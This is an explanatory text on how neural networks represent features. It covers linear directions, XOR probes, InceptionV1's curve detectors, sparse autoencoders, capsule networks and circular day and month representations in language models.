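Thresholds and labels can connect a binary feature to a single neuron. For a feature that many neurons share, one needs an account of how it sits in the layer as a whole. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give one for language models. They treat a concept as anything that can change while everything else stays the same, such as whether a word refers to a man or a woman. Each concept then comes with a set of pairs, such as "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman". A language model stores a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$, and the concept has a direction $d$ if every pair satisfies

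$$\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}) = \alpha\, d, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The number $\alpha$ may differ from pair to pair, but $d$ must be the same for all of them.

It follows that $d$ also governs the model's choice between the two words. The model turns the text so far into a vector $\lambda$ and gives each possible next word a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma(y))$. Therefore

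$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda \cdot (\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})) = \alpha\, \lambda \cdot d$$

A single linear function of $\lambda$ thus shows which word the model makes more likely in every such pair. Park and colleagues give a parallel definition for the text vectors, based on pairs such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". They prove that adding the resulting direction to $\lambda$ makes the female word more likely without affecting concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the word is English or French.

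An ordinary probe can confuse a feature with others that often occur alongside it, but a pair of inputs that differ only in that feature avoids this problem. If the French texts in a collection are mostly about men, a probe trained to detect gender may partly detect French. A pair that changes only the gender keeps the language fixed. Similarly, a probe trained to detect dogs may partly detect grass, because dogs often appear on it, but two versions of one photograph, with and without the dog's head, have the same grass.

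"Male" has a natural opposite, but it is unclear what should replace a dog's head. A cat's head, a blank patch and a headless dog would each give a different pair. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, raise this problem for concepts such as "is an animal", and extend the theory to concepts without natural opposites. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, add that the proofs apply only to a model's last layer. They also question one piece of evidence, Park, Choe and Veitch's finding that, with a suitable measure of angle, concepts that vary independently have directions nearly at right angles. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles too.

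Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested the definition by pairs on 46 image networks. Exact pairs are hard to find in photographs, and even a handwritten 2 and 3 usually differ in style. The researchers therefore paired images whose vectors in the network were close, assuming that such images differ little in other respects. They measured how well the differences between paired vectors lined up.

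Within one kind of image, such as hands or handwritten digits, the direction of the change from two to three was more consistent than chance in every network. But a direction found in one kind of image fitted another kind better than chance in only 47% of cases. For the change from dry to wet, the figures were 98% within one kind of image and 18% across kinds. In one network trained on labelled images, the direction from clean to dirty carpets fitted kitchens no better than chance. By the definition, that network has no single feature "dirty", although it may have one for dirty carpets and another for dirty kitchens. Even within one kind of image, the average cosine for counting ranged from only 0.45 to 0.86 in five of the networks, whereas the definition strictly requires 1.

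### Readable up to a stated error

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) examine what the next layer can do with a binary feature, which they call a Boolean feature. The usual requirement is that the feature be linearly separable, meaning that some linear readout $r \cdot a(x)$ is higher for every input with the feature than for any input without it.

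This condition is too weak to guarantee that the next layer can combine features. Suppose that the reading for a dog's head is between 0 and 0.49 when the head is absent and between 0.51 and 1 when it is present, and that the same holds for a ball. Both features are separable. A neuron that should detect a dog together with a ball might add the two readings, but a faint dog with a faint ball can give as little as 1.02, while a clear dog with no ball can give 1.49, so no threshold on the sum separates the two cases. Hänni and colleagues prove that in some cases no choice of weights for the next layer makes the combination separable.

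They therefore require that the reading come close to the feature's value on every input:

$$|\,r \cdot a(x) - f(x)\,| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x$$

The reading may include a constant. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every reading is within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, so a neuron that adds the readings for dog and ball, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU gives more than 0.8 when both are present and less than 0.2 otherwise. The condition is far stricter than requiring good precision and recall. If every possible threshold misclassifies at least one image, the direction fails for any $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5.

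Some features in superposition fail this test but are easy to recover with a ReLU. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, even the best purely linear reading has an error of up to 0.31, but a negative bias and a ReLU remove the interference when only one feature is present. Hänni and colleagues also describe a looser definition, which allows a ReLU after the reading and requires only a small average error.

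They also show that if few features are present at once, a wide enough layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of its input features readable to within an error of $\varepsilon$. The required width grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many neurons. Adler and Shavit (*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*) prove a lower bound for networks that must compute a particular set of features chosen from many possible ones. For a broad class of such tasks, including pairwise logical operations, computing $m$ features in superposition takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons.

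### Cat faces, car fronts and cat legs

Neuron 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, a polysemantic neuron for cats and cars, qualifies as a binary feature with the indicator "cat face OR car front OR cat legs" once its activation is thresholded. Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, 100 show cat faces, another 100 show car fronts and another 50 show only cat legs, and that the neuron fires on exactly these 250. Its precision is 40% as a detector of cat faces and also 40% as a detector of car fronts. As a detector of the OR, it has 100% precision and recall. The OR therefore scores highest, although nobody would call it a single property.

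Ruling out ORs altogether would also exclude the dog-head detector, which is an OR of heads that face left and heads that face right. The glossary of *Zoom In* calls features with several cases "multifaceted" and reserves "polysemantic" for those whose cases are unrelated. This distinction seems right, but it depends on facts about dogs, cats and cars that the indicator function does not contain.

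The definition by pairs helps a little, but the definition of a binary feature still lacks a rule for when several cases make up one property. Adding "a cat face or a car front" to a photograph means adding one or the other, and the two additions probably move the layer's activations in different directions. But adding a dog's head that faces left and adding one that faces right also move the activations in different directions while the two pathways are separate. These changes could move the activations the same way only after the pathways join, and the carpet and kitchen examples from Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that some ordinary concepts never reach that point.

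### The XOR puzzle

The XOR of two properties is 1 when exactly one of them is present. It is harder to read than an OR. Suppose a linear reading gives $c$ when neither property is present, and that the two properties add $p$ and $q$ to it. For the XOR, $c+p$ and $c+q$ must be above the threshold, while $c$ and $c+p+q$ must be below it. This is impossible, because both pairs have the same sum. At best, the reading gets three of the four combinations right, which is 75% if all four are equally common. To do better, the layer must contain something more than the two properties, such as their AND, since

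$$A \text{ XOR } B = A + B - 2\,(A \text{ AND } B)$$

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, found that language models make arbitrary XORs readable, after setting out to show the opposite. The test sentences were of the form "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy", half beginning with "Alice" and half with "Bob". Marks recorded the activations of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop and trained linear probes on them. The probes could read whether the sentence began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and the XOR of the two. Marks tried several other pairs of properties, including whether a text contained "true" and whether it ended in "banana", and found perfect or nearly perfect probes for every XOR.

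These functions have no natural names, and the model has no obvious use for them. Random weights alone do not seem to explain the result. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but did no better on the XOR than the 75% accuracy possible without an XOR feature. A reader who replied to the post found that random networks could make XORs readable, but only when the input contained many copies of each property. One explanation, proposed in another reply, is that the model computes each property slightly differently when the other is present. A probe can detect even a small difference of this kind if it is systematic. Marks favoured a related explanation, that many useful features each correlate slightly with the AND, and a probe can add them up. The effect may not be general. One reader who tried a similar test on a different model read both properties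 with over 90% accuracy but reached only 75% on their XOR.

No model could make all such combinations readable. There are about $2^n$ XORs of two or more of $n$ properties, and a reply to the post used a theorem by Forster to show that reading them all takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. The layer that Marks studied has 5,120 dimensions, too few for 25 properties.

Logic alone can't justify calling "Alice" and "not" basic features and their XOR a derived one, because $A$ is also the XOR of $B$ and ($A$ XOR $B$), just as "green" can be defined from "grue". Being an XOR also doesn't disqualify a property from being a feature. Truth is a property that people name, and it is an XOR in Marks's collection, where a statement is true if either the city is in the country named or the sentence contains "not", but not both.

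The activations offer some help, because they varied a great deal with "not" and with "Alice", while the XOR showed up only in weaker patterns of variation. Several participants in the discussion expected basic features to be stronger in this way, either because they are more useful to the model or because XORs are mostly side effects. But strength is a matter of degree, and even a strong pattern may not affect the output. In this case, the definition lacks a connection to the network's own computation. Marks counted a feature as linearly represented if a linear probe could classify it accurately, but he chose this weak sense only for the experiment and would normally use the term only for directions that the model itself uses.

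## Continuous features: the curve detector

A continuous feature assigns a real number to each input. A neuron's activation already does this, so it can be a candidate feature without any threshold, but we then have to say what the size of the number means. If a neuron detects curves, a high activation might mean that the image patch closely matches the neuron's ideal curve (degree of match), that the curve is bold, like a black line on white paper (intensity), or that a curve is very probably there even though the photograph is blurred (confidence).

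A single activation can mix the first two. Before the bias and the ReLU, a neuron's total is the dot product of its weights $w$ and its inputs $x$:

$$w \cdot x = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert \cos\varphi$$

Suppose doubling the contrast of an image doubles every input. The length $\lVert x \rVert$ then measures intensity, and $\cos\varphi$, which depends only on the pattern, measures the match. A perfect match ($\cos\varphi = 1$) at length 1 gives the same total as a poor one ($\cos\varphi = 0.5$) at length 2, so a faint, well-shaped curve can produce the same activation as a bold, badly shaped one.

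In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, Chris Olah makes intensity part of the definition of a linear representation. When a feature becomes more intense, its contribution to the activation vector should get longer without changing direction. By contrast, researchers can measure confidence from outside by collecting inputs that produce a certain activation and calculating the share that contain a curve. Anthropic calls this share the detector's specificity, which is the same as precision. A continuous feature can have a different specificity at every level of activation, while a thresholded neuron has only one.

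A threshold also throws away information that later layers could use. Suppose that one neuron responds most strongly to curves at 0° and another to curves at 40°, and that each response falls off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20°. For a curve at an angle of $\theta$ degrees,

$$a_1 = e^{-\theta^2/800}, \qquad a_2 = e^{-(\theta-40)^2/800}, \qquad \ln\frac{a_1}{a_2} = 2 - \frac{\theta}{10}$$

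A curve at 10° gives activations of 0.88 and 0.32, and a curve at 30° gives the same two numbers the other way round. The ratio of the activations gives the exact angle. With a threshold of 0.3, however, both neurons fire for every curve between about 9° and 31°, so the two binary values are the same for all these curves.

### Ten neurons and four claims

InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors in its layer mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, most strongly at one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it. Olah and colleagues found these neurons interesting because they lie between edge detectors, which nearly everyone in the field accepts, and detectors for things like ears and faces, which many researchers doubted. The same six researchers, with Nick Cammarata as lead author, then studied the ten neurons in detail and published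 the results in 2020.

Cammarata's team thought that people who disagree about whether a neuron detects curves may be disagreeing about different claims. It is fairly easy to show that there is usually a curve in the image when the neuron fires strongly. The team separated four claims that are more contentious:

- **Causality:** the neuron responds to curves themselves and not to something that tends to occur with them.
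- **Generality:** it responds to a wide variety of curves, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, and over a wide range of radii.
- **Purity:** it has no meaningful second function, so it is not polysemantic.
- **Family:** the curve neurons together cover all orientations.

A neuron can pass some of these tests and fail others. One that responded to clock faces would often fire on photographs with curves but would fail the causality test. One that responded to all curves and also to fur would pass the causality and generality tests but fail the purity test.

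### Seven arguments

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the neurons detect curves, and recommend using the same kinds of argument to test other features. The first four are based on how the neurons respond to images, and the last three on the weights that connect them to other neurons.

| Argument | Finding | Claim it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Images generated to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible show curves | Causality |
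| Dataset examples | ImageNet images that produce strong activations contain curves at the expected orientation; moderate ones contain less perfect curves | Purity |
| Synthetic examples | The neurons respond as expected to drawn curves with many orientations, curvatures and backgrounds | Generality |
| Joint tuning | When an image is rotated, one detector gradually stops firing and the next one starts | Family |
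| Feature implementation | The weights leading into the neurons form a recognisable method for detecting curves | Causality and purity |
| Feature use | Later neurons use the detectors to build circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature | None of the four directly |
| Handwritten circuit | Neurons with weights set by hand behave much like the originals | Causality |

Feature visualisation and photographs from the dataset make up for each other's weaknesses. Feature visualisation is good evidence of what causes the neuron to fire, because the procedure changes the image only in ways that make the neuron fire more. But it shows only the most extreme response. Photographs also cover ordinary levels of response, but a photograph of a clock contains a rim, hands and numerals as well as a curve, so it can't establish on its own which of these the neuron is responding to.

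The four claims are all about what makes the neuron fire, so they could all be true even if no later neuron used its output. The sixth argument goes further, showing with evidence from the later layers that the network uses the activation as information about curves.

Olah and colleagues accept that the seven arguments don't rule out a second kind of image that makes the neurons fire, but they conclude that any such images must be rare or produce weaker activations. This is a weaker claim than perfect purity, and it depends on how one counts the weak activations.

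### One neuron on photographs

Cammarata's team studied neuron 379 of mixed3b in the most detail. It fires in 11% of cases across the dataset. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, so it is far from firing on a typical patch. When it fires, its activations follow a roughly exponential distribution, so each equal increase in activation makes cases rarer by a similar factor.

The team sampled photographs at different levels of this distribution. The strongest activations came from curves much like those in the feature visualisation. Weakly positive activations came from curves that were too flat, at the wrong angle or otherwise imperfect. Totals near zero mostly came from straight lines and images with no arcs, and the most negative totals came from curves more than 45° away from the neuron's best orientation. The activation therefore mainly reflects how closely a curve matches the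 one the neuron detects. The negative totals also carry information about orientation, but the ReLU sets them to zero.

Many of the photographs that activated neuron 379 most strongly were of clocks. To check that it was responding to the curves in them, the team used attribution, which divides a neuron's total input among the neurons that feed into it. Each neuron in the previous layer contributes its activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to neuron 379. The team then generated images from the largest contributions to see which parts of each photograph had mattered, and these images showed the curves.

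Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The team had divided the range of activations into bins of 100 and sampled the same number of images from each, so that strong activations were well represented. He used four labels:

- "curve", for a curve close to the neuron's best orientation that crosses most of the image;
- "imperfect curve", for one with a significant defect, such as being too flat;
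- "opposing curve", for one more than 45° away;
- "unrelated", for an image with no curve.

The labels separated well by activation, with curves at the top of the range. Still, many images that made the neuron fire were labeled "unrelated". Attribution often revealed a subtle curve in them, which Cammarata had missed or taken for an illusion after looking at hundreds of curves in a row. The team suggested that in these cases the neuron detects curves better than people do. That may be true, but attribution is weaker evidence here than a fresh label from another person. Attribution shows which inputs excited the neuron, and some of those come from line and early curve detectors, which may themselves have fired by mistake.

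### Counting cases and weighting by activation

The labelled sample contained equal numbers of images from each bin, but in the dataset weak activations are far more common than strong ones. When the team corrected for this, the strong activations almost disappeared from the chart. Many of the images that activated the neuron weakly had no obvious curve.

The correction also made the neuron appear to miss most curves. Suppose that, out of a million patches, the neuron fires strongly on 1,000, all of them curves, and is silent on 890,000. If someone wrongly labels 1% of the silent patches as curves, the neuron seems to have missed 8,900 curves, and its recall appears to be about 10%. Cammarata's team gave no precision-recall curve because labelling errors would have dominated the recall.

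They preferred to weight each case by its activation. The average activation of a neuron is

$$\mathbb{E}[a] = \sum_a a \, P(a)$$

and each type of image contributes a share of this sum. Curves and imperfect curves contribute 55% for neuron 379, even though they are a small fraction of the cases in which it fires.

Such a gap between the two measures is typical of an exponential distribution. If the average activation among firings is $m$, the share of firings above a level $t$ is $e^{-t/m}$, and they supply a share $(1 + t/m)\,e^{-t/m}$ of the total activation. For example, the 5% of firings above three times the average supply 20% of the total.

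Counting cases shows what an image probably contains if all one knows is that the neuron fired. Weighting the cases by activation is a better guide to the neuron's role in the network, because it shows where the signal to the next layer comes from, and strong activations affect that layer more than weak ones. In the parts of the network that use max pooling, which passes on only the highest activation in a neighbourhood, weak activations may have no effect at all.

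But weighting by activation doesn't show that the neuron responds only to curves. The remaining 45% of the expected activation comes from images that Cammarata did not label as curves or imperfect curves. The team says that some of these images were mislabelled and that others are noisy and make the neuron misfire. Attribution found subtle curves in some of the images, which supports this explanation for those cases, but the 55% figure alone would also fit a neuron with a modest second function.

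### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

A tuning curve is a graph of a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus changes. Neuroscientists have long used tuning curves to study cells in the visual system. Cammarata's team took photographs that excited each curve detector, rotated them, and recorded the responses of all the detectors. Each detector had a roughly bell-shaped tuning curve around its best orientation, and as its response fell, the response of a detector tuned to a neighbouring orientation rose.

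Rotating an image can't change the radius of a curve or remove the objects around it, so the team also drew artificial curves, varying orientation and radius separately. These drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. The drawings contain no clocks, wheels or other objects, so this is strong evidence that a curve is enough to make the neurons fire. Changing the colour or filling in the shapes made little difference, which supports the claim that the neurons respond to curves in general.

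The neurons responded to a wider range of orientations when the curves were tighter, because a tighter arc of the same length contains more directions. An arc of length $L$ and radius $r$ turns through $L/r$ radians, so an arc 60 pixels long turns through about 57° if its radius is 60 pixels and about 115° if its radius is 30. More detectors therefore match the orientation of some part of the tighter arc.

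Straight edges also produced a partial response within a narrow band of orientations. To test whether the neurons respond to any shape at the right angle, the team drew sharp corners and gradually rounded them. A corner produced some response when either side lined up with part of the neuron's ideal curve, and more when both sides approximately did. The response grew as the corner became rounder. This is what we would expect if the neurons respond to corners and edges to the extent that they resemble curves, so it would be a mistake to count these weak responses as a second function.

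The drawings also showed that, in some places, a barely visible change in orientation or curvature shifted the activation by several standard deviations. An ideal measure of how well a patch matches a curve would change smoothly, so the activation only approximates it. The team found similar fragility in edge detectors as early as the network's second layer, and expected that an attacker who could alter individual pixels would find worse cases. The curve feature may therefore be a robust property of photographs even though this neuron does not measure it robustly.

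Drawn curves can mislead researchers who test a neuron with nothing else. With these, neuron 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, with some puzzling responses at two other angles. But photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata's team concluded that the neuron is better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions, and acknowledged that such descriptions involve judgement.

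### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

The tests so far examine which function from images to numbers the neuron computes. The weights show how the network computes it. The earliest layers detect edges at various angles, and later neurons combine these into rough line detectors, then into proper line detectors and small early curve detectors, and finally into the curve detectors of mixed3b. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a similar progression from lines to curves in a very different kind of image network.

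Olah and colleagues examined the last step, where an early curve detector connects to a full one at the same orientation through a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. The strong positive weights lie along the shape of a curve, so the full detector's total is highest when small pieces of curve line up along one larger arc. The grid slightly simplifies the real network, because it is the product of two successive sets of weights and ignores a ReLU between them. The researchers don't understand the role of the many smaller weights.

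In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested this account by building the circuit themselves, choosing the weights from their understanding of the method instead of copying them from InceptionV1. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described the result as a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a small Python program to fill in the weights. A short program can produce the circuit's roughly 50,000 weights because each family of neurons consists of one pattern rotated to different orientations.

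The hand-coded neurons approximated the learned ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, Neel Nanda writes that putting the hand-coded neurons into the network mostly recovered its original performance. They handle colours and textures less well than the learned neurons do.

This is a demanding test because neurons built from an explanation that left out an essential step would have fired on the wrong shapes or not at all, even if the explanation sounded convincing in words. The result shows that the method described is enough to detect curves roughly as InceptionV1 does. It also makes it less likely that the original neurons have a hidden second function, because a method that uses only lines and curves reproduces most of their behaviour.

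It does not prove that InceptionV1 uses exactly this method. Different weights can compute nearly the same function, especially on a limited set of drawings, and the small weights that the researchers left out may matter on real photographs. The difference in handling colour and texture suggests that some of them do. Nanda lists two ways to extend the work. One is to measure how much performance a hand-coded version could recover if it included colour. The other is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations that should not matter if their explanation is right, then check that the network still behaves the same way.

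### The missing orientations

The ten neurons in mixed3b do not fully support the family claim, because they don't cover every orientation equally well. Cammarata's team plotted their tuning curves around a circle, with distance from the centre showing the strength of the response at each orientation. The plot had two large gaps near the top and smaller ones near the bottom. The team pointed out that the layer also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and help to fill the gaps, but these neurons don't satisfy the purity claim as single-curve detectors.

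Gorton looked for the missing detectors with a sparse autoencoder trained on the part of mixed3b where the curve neurons are concentrated. Some latents closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to orientations that no neuron responded to strongly. Gorton tested them with the same kind of drawn curves as Cammarata's team, varying both orientation and radius, so the tuning curves of latents and neurons can be compared directly.

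A double-curve neuron split mainly into three latents. Two responded to single curves, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell and the maximum activations of the two single-curve latents rose. This supports the idea that the neuron helps represent two separate curve features in superposition. It also shows that the latents found depend partly on the penalty, which the researcher chooses.

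The training data may also favour strong responses. Most positions in an image produce small activations, so Gorton saved computation by sampling positions in proportion to the size of their activations. To avoid being misled by the best examples, Gorton then inspected images from ten levels across each latent's range. There is convincing evidence that the new curve detectors are directions that respond to curves at particular angles. But Gorton did not rebuild their circuits or test how later layers use them, so the evidence for them is narrower than for the original neurons.

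Two years later, in *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied the same neurons using a method that groups directions into blocks. A single block stayed active for curves at all orientations. The researchers argue that both the neurons and Gorton's latents give a "fractured view" of one feature whose value is orientation. On their account, the network does not contain a separate feature for each latent's range of orientations, and the large number of curve latents is an artefact of the autoencoder.

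The method assumes that activations are sums of a few low-dimensional shapes, so it is designed to keep such a family together. The single block shows that this description fits the activations well, but the individual detectors are still real. Each responds more strongly the more closely the input matches a curve at its own angle, and the later neurons for circles and spirals connect to each detector through its own weight.

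Cammarata's team had found that curve detectors in the earlier layers conv2d2 and mixed3a have "echoes", weak second responses to curves turned by 180°, which disappear by mixed3b. The block may also explain these echoes. Fel and colleagues broke down its response to a rotating curve into waves that repeat once, twice or three times per full turn, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The second wave has the same value for a curve and its 180° rotation, so a neuron that draws mainly on this wave responds equally to both. Fel and colleagues argue that certain curve neurons with a 180° pattern work this way.

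## Vector-valued features: orientation, pose and other features with several dimensions

Each curve detector in InceptionV1 outputs a single number, but together the detectors cover the orientation of a curve, which a single number can't represent adequately. Writing orientation as an angle puts 359° and 1° at opposite ends of the scale, although the two curves look almost the same. A scale that changes smoothly as the curve turns avoids this jump, but it must give the same number to some pair of opposite orientations. This is because the difference between the number for an orientation and the number for its opposite reverses sign after half a turn, so it must pass through zero on the way.

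Two numbers are enough to represent an angle $\theta$, as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ on a circle. Other properties need several numbers because they vary in several ways. An object's pose includes its position, size and orientation, and a colour has a lightness as well as a hue.

### Eight detectors for one angle

Suppose that a layer has eight curve detectors, 45° apart. A detector whose best orientation is $\varphi$ responds to a curve at orientation $\theta$ with $\max(0, \cos(\theta - \varphi))$. To read the orientation from the eight activations, multiply each one by the unit vector that points in that detector's best orientation, then add the results. For a curve at 30°:

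| Detector | Response | Response × unit vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.87 | (0.87, 0.00) |
| 45° | 0.97 | (0.68, 0.68) |
| 90° | 0.50 | (0.00, 0.50) |
| 315° | 0.26 | (0.18, −0.18) |
| The other four | 0 | (0.00, 0.00) |
| Sum | | (1.73, 1.00) |

The sum points at exactly 30°. The method works for every angle because the ReLU loses no information when detectors come in opposite pairs. For example, only one of the detectors at 0° and 180° can fire at a time, and whichever fires contributes $\cos\theta$ times the unit vector at 0°. The four pairs sum to $2(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$.

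If a fainter curve halves every response, the sum becomes (0.87, 0.50), which is half as long but still points at 30°. The length therefore measures intensity and the direction measures orientation. No single detector encodes the orientation. Without the one at 45°, the sum would be (1.05, 0.32), which points at 17°. The scheme gives a wrong orientation if a patch contains two equally strong curves at 0° and 90° and their responses add up. The sum then points at 45°, although neither curve has that orientation.

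As the curve turns through 360°, the eight activations trace a closed loop in activation space. This loop is an example of a feature manifold, the shape traced by the values of a vector-valued feature. It is not quite a flat circle, because a wave that repeats once per turn accounts for only 84% of the variation in the eight activations, and a wave that repeats twice accounts for another 15%. Narrower tuning curves put more of the variation into the faster waves, which may explain why these waves are stronger in the curve block that Fel and colleagues found in InceptionV1.

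### Capsule networks

Some researchers tried to build vector-valued features into image networks from the start. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, replaced single neurons with capsules, small groups of neurons whose activations form a vector. The vector's length stands for the probability that a certain kind of object or part is present. Its direction stands for the pose, along with other properties such as deformation and texture. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the network shortens each capsule's total input $s$ to

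$$v = \frac{\lVert s \rVert^2}{1 + \lVert s \rVert^2}\,\frac{s}{\lVert s \rVert}$$

This changes the length but not the direction. Inputs of length 0.1, 1 and 10 give outputs of length 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99.

Each capsule multiplies its vector by learned matrices to predict the vectors of capsules in the next layer. A capsule for noses, for example, could predict the position and tilt of the whole face. If a capsule for mouths makes the same prediction, the face capsule produces a long vector. The network computes the higher capsules' outputs in rounds, usually three, and each round strengthens the connections whose predictions agree with those outputs. Sabour and colleagues called this procedure routing by agreement.

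Their main network classified handwritten digits from MNIST and had one final capsule of 16 numbers for each digit. They trained a decoder to redraw the image from the vector of the correct digit's capsule, so they could change one number at a time and see how the drawing changed. One of the 16 numbers almost always controlled the digit's width. Others controlled the thickness of the strokes, the slant, or a local detail such as the size of the loop in a 6, and some controlled a mixture of properties.

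The capsule network misclassified 0.25% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for a conventional network with over four times as many weights. On digits that had been slightly rotated, stretched or otherwise distorted, a capsule network reached 79% accuracy and a conventional one 66%, though neither had seen such digits in training. Capsule networks did less well on colour photographs. An ensemble of seven had an error rate of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the first conventional networks tested on it.

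Sabour and colleagues explicitly made the strong assumption that each location contains at most one object of the kind a capsule represents. The same limitation arises with two curves, because a single vector can describe only one pose.

Capsules led to much further research but never worked well on large collections of photographs. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) report in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* that the best capsule network had reached 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet, while other networks had passed 90%. To find out why, they trained 121 versions on distorted digits and CIFAR-10. Routing was supposed to assemble parts into different wholes for different images, but the connections in the middle layers hardly changed from one image to the next. In a typical network with 16 capsules per layer, only about six were still in use by the fourth layer, because the training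 signal had become too weak to reach the rest. Rotating or shifting an object should change only the direction of a capsule's vector, but the length also changed, and it changed more as the distortion grew.

Work on capsules continues on a small scale. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) follows capsules of two numbers each through 20 rounds of routing. Three settled close to length 1 and a fourth shrank towards zero, as intended in the original design. The failure of capsule networks on photographs is evidence against building and training networks this way, but it is little evidence about whether ordinary networks develop vector-valued features without being designed to.

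### Addition and scaling

If ordinary networks do have such features, the linear representation hypothesis needs restating, since its usual formula gives every feature a single direction. In Anthropic's notes of July 2024, Chris Olah wrote that his team's earlier definition had run together two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the second much more important and gave two conditions for it:

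- **Composition as addition:** when several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of what each would contribute alone.
- **Intensity as scaling:** a change in a feature's intensity changes only the length of its contribution.

A feature with several dimensions can satisfy both conditions, but they restrict the shape of its manifold. Contributions add up without confusion if each manifold lies at right angles, or nearly so, to the other features, though Olah notes that this is not strictly necessary. The second condition restricts the shape more. Every point on the manifold must lie on a ray from zero along which only the intensity changes, so differences in meaning must be differences in angle.

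Suppose a layer represented the size of a ball by a point on a straight line through zero, with small balls at (1, 0) and large ones at (3, 0). A small ball at triple intensity would then have the same representation as a large one. To satisfy the condition, the line has to bend so that each size has its own angle.

The condition holds for a circle around zero but fails for a circle to one side of it. If the circle has radius 1 and its centre is at (3, 0), the ray from zero along the horizontal axis crosses it at both (2, 0) and (4, 0), so two opposite values differ only in intensity. Lifting the circle into a third dimension gives each value its own ray, and together the rays form a cone with its tip at zero.

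Engels and colleagues wrote the general formula for activations made of such features:

$$a(x) \approx V_1 f_1(x) + V_2 f_2(x) + \dots + V_n f_n(x)$$

Each $f_i(x)$ is now a short list of numbers, and $V_i$ is a matrix with one column, or direction, for each number in the list. For the orientation of a curve, $V f(x)$ is $\cos\theta$ times one direction plus $\sin\theta$ times another. If every list has length 1, the formula reduces to the usual one. Engels and colleagues require that the spaces spanned by different matrices be nearly at right angles, as single directions are in ordinary superposition. They also require that no $f_i$ can be split into simpler features, and give a statistical test for this.

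Neither condition guarantees that the next layer can tell neighbouring values apart. On a circle, the vectors for two curves 30° apart have a cosine of 0.87, so a neuron looking for one will respond strongly to the other. Olah suggests that a network may bend a manifold through extra dimensions to keep such values distinct. Adding a second wave of equal size does this:

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta)$$

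The cosine for curves 30° apart is now only 0.68, but the similarity no longer falls steadily as the angle between curves grows. It drops to −0.5 for curves 90° apart, then rises to 0 for opposite curves. Olah therefore warns against treating whatever lies outside the first few dimensions of a manifold as noise.

### Days and months on a circle

The best-known vector-valued features come from language models. Engels and colleagues looked for them in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, using sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that an autoencoder would spend many latents on a circle, and that the directions of those latents would be similar because they all lie in one plane. Their search had three steps:

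1. Group the autoencoder's latents by the similarity of their directions.
2. Rebuild the model's activations using only the latents in one group.
3. Plot the rebuilt activations along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and look for shapes that no single direction could produce.

In GPT-2, one group produced the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Mistral also had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, while the first measured intensity, and the circle's radius changed with it. Engels and colleagues therefore describe the full shape as a cone, which is the expected shape if intensity scales a circle that is not centred on zero.

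To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them 49 prompts that depend on the day, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 that depend on the month, such as "Four months from January is". Mistral answered 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 despite having both circles, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

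The researchers then intervened on the larger models. They fitted a linear map from the activations at the word for the day to a circle with seven equally spaced points. They replaced the original day's point with another day's and set everything else in the layer to its average over all the prompts, so that the rest of the layer carried no information about the original day. If the model uses the circle to identify the day, its answer should change to match the new day.

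They measured the result by subtracting the new answer's logit (the score that the model turns into a probability) from the original answer's. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference for days was −2.58. A difference of that size makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the original. In the early layers, changing the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole layer. The effect disappeared after the model had copied the day to the end of the prompt, around layers 15 to 17.

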